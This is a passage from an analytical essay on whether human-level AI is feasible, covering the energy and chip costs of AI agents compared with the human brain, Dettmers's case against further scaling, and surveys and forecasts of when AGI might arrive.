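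Sharing would help the coding agent less. It used 58 joules per token, partly because it had to process a growing record of its own work and partly because it waited for tests to run. During those waits, the GPUs' power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the server's other processors stayed busy.

Other measurements of the same kind of repair are far lower. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 watt-hours for a single agent running a slightly older Qwen model of the same size. That agent wrote about 15,000 tokens per task, while Luo and colleagues' figures imply about 51,000. It also ran on a faster GPU with less precise arithmetic. The 16 watt-hours covers only the GPU and excludes its idle power draw. Luo and colleagues found that GPU readings alone miss 41% to 45% of a server's energy, so the true figure is probably nearer 30 watt-hours.

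Energy use also depends on how engineers organize the agents. Cho and colleagues measured 1.5 to 2.5 times as much energy use when several agents worked on a task as when one did, largely because the agents kept searching the same files and writing out what they found. They cut energy use by 11% to 30% by assigning the searches to one agent with a memory of earlier searches. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) also found that energy use generally rises with the complexity of the agent system.

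Failed attempts use energy as well. *AgentStop* (2026) tested a small model on consumer hardware and measured about 3 watt-hours per failed repair. The model succeeded 18.8% of the time. If its successes took about as much energy as its failures, it used about 16 watt-hours per solved task, including the failed attempts.

These comparisons count only the energy a person uses in one hour of thinking, but people also use energy while they sleep and eat. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Dividing the whole week's energy use by those 40 hours gives 84 watt-hours per working hour for the brain, or 420 for the whole body. By the whole-body figure, Luo and colleagues' 830 watt-hours equals about two hours of a person's work. The energy used by idle machines should also be counted, and it makes up about a tenth of the total in Google's figure.

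Training also uses energy, and the amount per task depends on how much people use the model. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in 2024. At 700 watts per GPU, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. This is about as much energy as 1,200 people's bodies use by the age of 20. It adds about 22 watt-hours per task if the model performs a billion tasks, or 22 kilowatt-hours if it performs a million. The second figure is far more than any of the tasks above took to run.

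### Electricity bills and wages

The claim on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* that a machine could draw 10,000 times as much power as a brain, or 200 kilowatts, and still have electricity bills below the minimum wage holds only where power is cheap or wages are high. The largest gap in efficiency that a given wage would cover is

$$g = \frac{w}{0.02 \times c}$$

- $g$ is how many times more power the machine uses than a brain.
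- $w$ is the hourly wage in dollars.
- $c$ is the price of a kilowatt-hour in dollars.
- 0.02 is the brain's power in kilowatts.

At the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the largest gap is about 3,600. A gap of 10,000 would require electricity at 3.6 cents. In Britain, where the adult minimum wage in 2026 is £12.71 (about $17), it would require electricity at 8.5 cents. Few British companies pay that little for power, but the machine could run in another country. So the claim is plausible for rich countries with high minimum wages.

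The gap is much smaller for current systems. Luo and colleagues' server drew about 1.4 kilowatts on the coding tasks, as much as 70 brains, and that electricity costs 14 cents an hour. The model it ran can't do everything a person can, and more capable models may need more power, but power use could rise about 50-fold before it matched that of 3,600 brains.

A bigger problem is that the claim leaves out the hardware. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that in August 2024 customers could rent an H100, the Nvidia chip from the previous section, for $1 to $2 an hour. The chip's electricity costs about 7 cents an hour. A 200-kilowatt machine would need about 286 of these chips, so renting it would cost roughly $290 to $570 an hour. No employer would pay that to replace a minimum-wage worker.

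At the same prices, a more efficient machine looks affordable. Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not enough to match a brain. At that speed, the work would need one H100 and cost $1 to $2 an hour. At the high end of his range, 10^17, it would need 100 chips and cost $100 to $200 an hour, about what a client might pay a specialist. Those rental prices may have been unsustainably low, since Latent Space puts the cost of an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, which is at least $1.43 an hour over four years of constant use. Whether human-level machines would be affordable therefore depends much more on the price of chips than on the price of electricity.

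### Dettmers's case against further scaling

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that chips will soon stop improving. He is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let large models run on less memory. His main objection is that people discuss AGI as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical".

A computer has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and Dettmers says that the resources this takes grow with the square of the distance. Shrinking transistors reduces the resources needed for arithmetic much faster than it reduces those needed for moving data. He thinks a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 operations per second on one chip, but no memory could supply data fast enough to use that capacity.

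His next premise is that steady improvement requires exponentially growing resources. In a simple version, a system's capability is

$$S = a \log_2 (B \times q \times m)$$

- $S$ is the system's score on some scale.
- $a$ is the gain from each doubling of resources.
- $B$ is the budget.
- $q$ is how much computation a dollar buys.
- $m$ is how much use the developers' methods make of each unit of computation.

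While $q$ doubled every few years, developers could make steady progress without a similarly large increase in spending. If $q$ and $m$ stop growing, ten more gains of size $a$ require 1,024 times the budget.

Dettmers thinks $q$ has nearly stopped. He says GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as special circuits for AI arithmetic, faster memory and numbers with fewer bits. Numbers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and he sees little to gain from going lower. He expects improvements in the connections between chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He considers the transformer, the design behind most current models, close to physically optimal, which leaves little room for $m$ to grow. He concludes that scaling has one or perhaps two years left.

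The point about memory is well supported. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, lowering each GPU's power limit from 600 to 400 watts didn't slow the model's mathematical reasoning, because the processors were mostly waiting for data. The model's parameters take up 54 gigabytes, and the server produced 48 tokens per second, so it had to read about 2.6 terabytes per second. It performed only about 2.6 trillion arithmetic operations per second, while a single GPU of that kind can perform hundreds of trillions.

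The claim that GPUs have stopped improving is much weaker. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while prices doubled about every five years and power consumption about every 15, so performance per dollar doubled about every two years and performance per watt about every 1.6. The switch to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers can't explain these gains, because the paper measures each level of precision separately. But the trend does include the special AI circuits that Dettmers counts as a one-off improvement, and an average over two decades could hide a recent slowdown.

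Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Prices also rose, so bandwidth per dollar took roughly ten years to double. The rate of hardware improvement therefore depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits a system, and memory is the limit for a model that serves one user at a time.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at UC San Diego who also works for the cloud company Together AI, published a reply a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument that developers use current chips inefficiently. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20% of the chips' theoretical speed, and models in use often achieve less than 10%. Fu also points out that existing models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and much larger clusters of new chips were still to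 come.

*The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* similarly criticizes forecasts for usually counting the theoretical speed of chips rather than the speed systems achieve in practice.

Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but it is limited. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, a little over two doublings, and no real system reaches 100%. In Dettmers's terms, this is another gain that developers can make only once, so it would delay the end of scaling but not prevent it.

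New methods may matter more than better chips, and some good evidence comes from Dettmers's own early work on coding agents. He started with a model with 8 billion parameters that solved almost none of the tasks on SWE-bench. The model often copied function names wrongly, so he made the software look for the closest match, which raised the success rate to 7%. Making sure that the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14%. Further fixes raised it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored at the time, and none of the fixes required a better chip. Easy fixes like these do run out, as Dettmers would say, but nobody knows how many remain.

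The two researchers agree about more than their titles suggest. In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said that AI agents were already useful. They disagree partly about the definition of AGI. Dettmers requires an AGI to do physical work and argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect. Even if he is right about robots, a machine could still outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

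Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. He could point to GPT-4.5, a huge model that OpenAI released in February 2025. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal two months later and shut it down in July, which suggests that the extra size wasn't worth the cost at the time. But models have improved quickly in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics and unfamiliar games don't look like a plateau. Developers don't say how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Progress from better methods would fit his view of scaling but not his conclusion about AGI.

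### Efficiency after current chips

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can reach at most 200 times their 2023 efficiency. They will reach that limit around 2035 if performance per watt keeps doubling every 1.6 years, or around 2044 if it doubles every 2.7 years. Dettmers's expectation that this kind of progress will end is therefore reasonable, but these dates are much later than his.

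Other kinds of hardware might continue the trend. A commenter on Dettmers's essay objected that he had ignored memristors, which can store a number and compute with it in the same place. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) recommends chips that copy features of the brain. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, communicates by brief spikes, as neurons do. The paper also recommends sparse networks, in which most possible connections are missing and most units are inactive at any moment. In a fully connected network, doubling the number of units quadruples the number of connections, and energy use grows with the number of connections.

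Ordinary chips can already take advantage of sparsity. One model that Cho and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. It used 2.9 watt-hours of GPU energy per software repair, less than a fifth of what the 27-billion-parameter model used.

Energy per request can fall much faster than the hardware alone would allow. Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year before its 2025 report, thanks to changes in the models, the software and how it uses its machines. That rate can't last for long, and using less energy per request doesn't guarantee lower total consumption, because people may make more requests. The IEA expects data centres to use nearly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

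### Power plants, chips and the number of copies

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so data centres can afford to pay a lot for it. If the price of power doubled, an H100 that rents for $2 an hour would cost 7 cents more per hour to run. High prices are therefore unlikely to stop construction, but a long wait for a grid connection or a gas turbine could. In 2025, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the estimate of chip limits, and his colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think.

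*Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains why suppliers may be slow to respond. Companies that make turbines, transformers and switchgear would have to build new factories, which pay for themselves only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. These companies have low profit margins and lost money on earlier booms, so they have good reason to wait even if AI developers are in a hurry. The developers also need skilled workers to build the sites.

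The supply of memory and chips is another limit. In a discussion of *The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, one participant asks whether the main bottleneck might move from high-bandwidth memory to advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. Better packaging could also speed up access to memory, which would ease the problem Dettmers describes.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* allow a rough estimate of how many human-level machines the existing chips could run. At the end of 2025 the world had about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Each performs about 2.5×10^15 operations per second, so the total for all AI chips was about 2×10^22. The table shows how many machines that total could run at three points in Carlsmith's range, and how many 946 megawatts of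 H100s could run.

| Operations per second per machine | Machines on all AI chips, end of 2025 | Machines on 946 MW of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 135 million |
| 10^15 | 21 million | 1.4 million |
| 10^17 | 210,000 | 14,000 |

These figures are too high because memory would sometimes slow the processors, and cooling and other equipment would also need power. They also depend on someone having written the right software. Still, the number of machines that could run depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. At 10^13 operations per second, there could be one machine for every four people on Earth. At 10^17, there would be about as many machines as there are people in a medium-sized city, although each machine could work day and night.

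A brain needs only 20 watts, so energy is a poor argument against the physical feasibility of human-level machines. It does affect their economic feasibility, mostly through the number and price of the chips that turn electricity into useful computation. A shortage of power or chips would also limit how many copies people could run and how quickly they could add more. If human-level machines needed 10^17 operations per second, their owners would probably reserve them for work such as drug design until chips became cheaper, rather than use them to replace minimum-wage workers.

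## What surveys and forecasts say about dates

Forecasts of when machines will become more capable than people range from 2027 to the end of this century or later. Shortages of power or chips could delay such machines, but nobody knows how long they would take to arrive even without shortages. A critic might reasonably reply that if nobody can say when they will arrive, nobody knows how to build them, and perhaps they can't be built.

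### When and whether

A geologist can be almost sure that a fault will produce another large earthquake without knowing in which decade. In the same way, someone can be unsure when AGI will arrive but nearly certain that it is possible. The chance that it arrives by year $t$ is

$$P(t) = q \, F(t)$$

- $q$ is the chance that it ever arrives. This is somewhat lower than the chance that it is possible, because people might never build something that they could.
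- $F(t)$ is the chance that it arrives by year $t$ if it ever does.

If $q$ is 99% and arrival is equally likely in each of the next 300 years, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is only 3.3%.

Years that pass without AGI lower $q$ by the same rule as a failed search for a barrier, with $F(t)$ in place of the chance that the search would have succeeded. The drop depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to AGI arriving in those years. For example, a forecaster who gave no probability to AGI before 2100 would not change $q$ if it had not arrived by 2050.

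A forecast date can keep receding even if the forecaster made no mistake. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 2.3% chance of happening each year. The median wait is then about 30 years, and it stays at 30 years after each year without the discovery. But the chance of going 60 years without the discovery is only about a quarter, so a forecaster who started out 95% sure that AGI would ever arrive should by then be about 83% sure.

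A receding date would be good evidence of an unknown obstacle under four conditions:

- Forecasters gave a substantial probability to dates that have passed.
- They kept the same definition, so the date didn't recede because the standard rose.
- Developers were free to try and had enough money and hardware, so a war, a ban or a deliberate slowdown doesn't explain the delay.
- Progress on measurable parts of the problem stalled, and nobody could identify why.

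Since the 1950s, enthusiasts have expected fusion power stations within a few decades. The Sun runs on fusion, so the delays are evidence that such power stations are difficult and expensive to build, not that physics forbids fusion. Human brains likewise show that physics allows human-level intelligence, so even a century of failure to build AGI at that level would count mainly against its technical and economic feasibility.

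Disagreement among forecasters that never narrows is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that they have no good way to turn what they know about AI into a date.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

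The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these instructions in *AI Impacts Survey*.

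In the 2016 and 2022 rounds, respondents gave a 50% chance of such machines by around 2060. That date moved earlier, to 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the 2024 round. The expected wait therefore fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

When respondents were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, their answer was 2098. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. It suggests that many respondents don't work out their dates from a model of AI progress, and that the wording has a big effect on what comes to mind.

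Smaller changes in wording matter too. The survey gives some people a year and asks for a probability, and gives others a probability and asks for a year. Framing can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organization RAND.

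The analysts' choices also affect the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, then combine the curves. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 10 years and 20% within 20. A straight line through these points reaches 50% after 50 years, but a curve that assumes a constant yearly chance fits them nearly as well and reaches 50% after 62.

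Few surveys ask whether AGI is possible at all, but an online survey of 103 AI researchers, run by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, did. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and only 3.9%, or four people, thought nobody could build it. Yet 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought the same of superintelligence, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. A sample this small can't represent the field, but it shows that a researcher can doubt current methods and still think AGI is possible.

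The same distinction applies to a 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific association for AI, which received 475 responses. About three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but this is a view about only one route to AGI. The Decoder's article on the survey, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, has an accurate headline.

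Researchers' opinions are some evidence about technical feasibility, because they know which problems their field has failed to solve. But survey respondents read the same papers and use the same models, so a thousand similar answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent observations. The respondents could all be wrong about an obstacle that nobody has encountered yet.

### A panel and a forecasting site

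The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its definition of AGI sets a standard that no individual human could meet. A commercially available system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

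Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Since a median year implies a 50% chance by that date, the experts' figures give roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

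| Year | Chance by then, if before 2100 | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, so the popular summary that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their confidence. If 2065 passed without AGI, the chance of seeing it before 2100 would fall from 80% to 50%.

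The last column is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three panelists might give chances of 60%, 80% and 95% that AGI will arrive before 2100, and chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that, if it does, it will arrive by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%.

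The remaining 20% combines the chance that AGI is impossible with the chances that it arrives after 2100, costs more than five times as much as a person, or never convinces most of the panel.

Forecasting the panel's verdict also differs from forecasting the event. A panelist might be sure that AGI will exist by 2050 but doubt that colleagues will admit it. In an early report on another question, the Forecasting Research Institute presented guesses about what panelists would say as probabilities of the event itself. An update to its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges that it revised the report after readers objected.

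Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement among experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The four tests for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus are a much easier target. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the site's weaker and stronger AGI questions have gone from about 50 years away to about five. Between August 2025 and July 2026, however, the forecast for the weaker version moved later, to August 2028. This is a small example of a receding date, but it doesn't meet the conditions for an unknown obstacle, because AI improved rapidly over those months. A question like this can also stay open simply because nobody has put one system through all the required tests.

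### Dates from trends

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extrapolates measurements instead of polling people. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

A simple version of the group's method uses METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete. It multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed, as Krauss did for computer efficiency.

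The longest measured horizon at 80% success was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. If an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years (6,000 hours) and the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, the coder arrives in late 2031. If it needs a horizon of one working year and the horizon doubles every four months, it arrives in late 2029.

Those are the old and new assumptions of the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he shortened the doubling time because of new measurements and lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates are earlier than the simple calculation gives because the group also thinks the trend itself may accelerate.

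The required horizon is the weakest part of the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group admits that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people strongly disagree about how much the trend will speed up. The group now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each doubling applies to the gain over their original speed, so programmers who are 1.5 times as fast with AI become twice as fast after one doubling and three times as fast after two.

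The group's dates have moved in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns* reports that at the end of 2025 the group expected superintelligence in 2034. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Such a system would be worth more to a company than the best human research team working without AI.

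METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so its estimate can't support a precise date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

Trends across ordinary jobs look steadier. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in late 2025. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030. If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate, the figure in mid-2030 would be about 93%.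 But "success" means work of minimally sufficient quality, so even 97% wouldn't make AI better than a good professional.

### Individual forecasts

In January 2026, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, but by October he expected it in two to three. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. For him, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing a system by training it on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which almost no physicist of the time could have done.

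In November 2026, his colleague Legg raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a series of scientific results obtained with AI, according to Inc. Russia. Independent experts had not yet checked all of those results. Both men work for a company that sells AI, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, but they also see unreleased systems that most survey respondents don't.

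Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI that improves AI could bring the date forward, while a shortage of computing power or poor long-term memory in AI systems could push it back. He gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

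At the other extreme, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at under 0.1%, arguing mainly that AI learns too slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, first studied human games and then needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice to reach the top league. Even a professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times faster.

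The writer argues that more data can't make up for this difference. Nobody has recordings of most psychotherapy sessions or private negotiations, and jobs keep changing, so a machine that needs thousands of times as much experience as a person will always be out of date. Someone replied that an AI could automate a lot of work even if it learns less efficiently, because it is much faster and cheaper than a person.

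Training does have the weakness the writer describes, but a trained model can also learn during a task. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person to work out the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The writer also claimed in late 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct, novel idea in any field. That is no longer plausible, since OpenAI has published hundreds of AI solutions to open mathematical problems, even if some turn out to contain errors. Slow learning over months on the job is still a good reason to expect a later date, but not to be 99.9% sure of one. The writer also accepts that researchers will eventually solve these problems, barring catastrophe, so even this forecast is only about timing.

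### Why the dates differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the targets are side by side.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
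| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation, and most panelists agree | About 40% by 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI could take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

The forecasts also come from different times. A researcher who answered in December 2024 had seen none of the models from 2025 or 2026.

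The expert panel and Alexander give quite different dates even though they have similar kinds of work in mind, so definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often disagree. One reason is that nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, six years of progress would happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters.

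Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Samples from the AI safety community are skewed toward early dates because, as a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out, people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety. In an older survey that GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports, ordinary Americans expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than the experts did, giving even odds that it would arrive by 2026.

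### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet check how well any group predicts AGI, but many have forecast smaller steps. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and AI experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) published these figures afterward.

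*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the following 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts predicted somewhat slower progress, and the leaders of AI companies predicted slightly faster progress. Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, had himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated it.

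Bold public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success, the Olympiad medal, among the five predictions it had settled by September. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, outsmart any human, and join the workforce as agents. The poor result is unsurprising because the site selects the loudest predictions.

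Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on tests that a computer can score and overestimated how soon AI would replace people at work. Replacing people is closer to what most definitions of AGI require, so success on benchmarks isn't a reason to make every AGI date earlier by the same amount.

Almost every group of forecasters has moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds this shift in all five, but argues that none is especially reliable. Steady movement in one direction is a sign of poor forecasting, because someone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now.

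Some forecasts may never be settled. In October 2026, the annual *State of AI Report* predicted that AGI would arrive in 2027. It gave no definition of AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly, as Jason Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. AI Futures' prediction for the same year is clearer, but it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, and 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, the failed prediction will provide almost no evidence about whether people could have built one.
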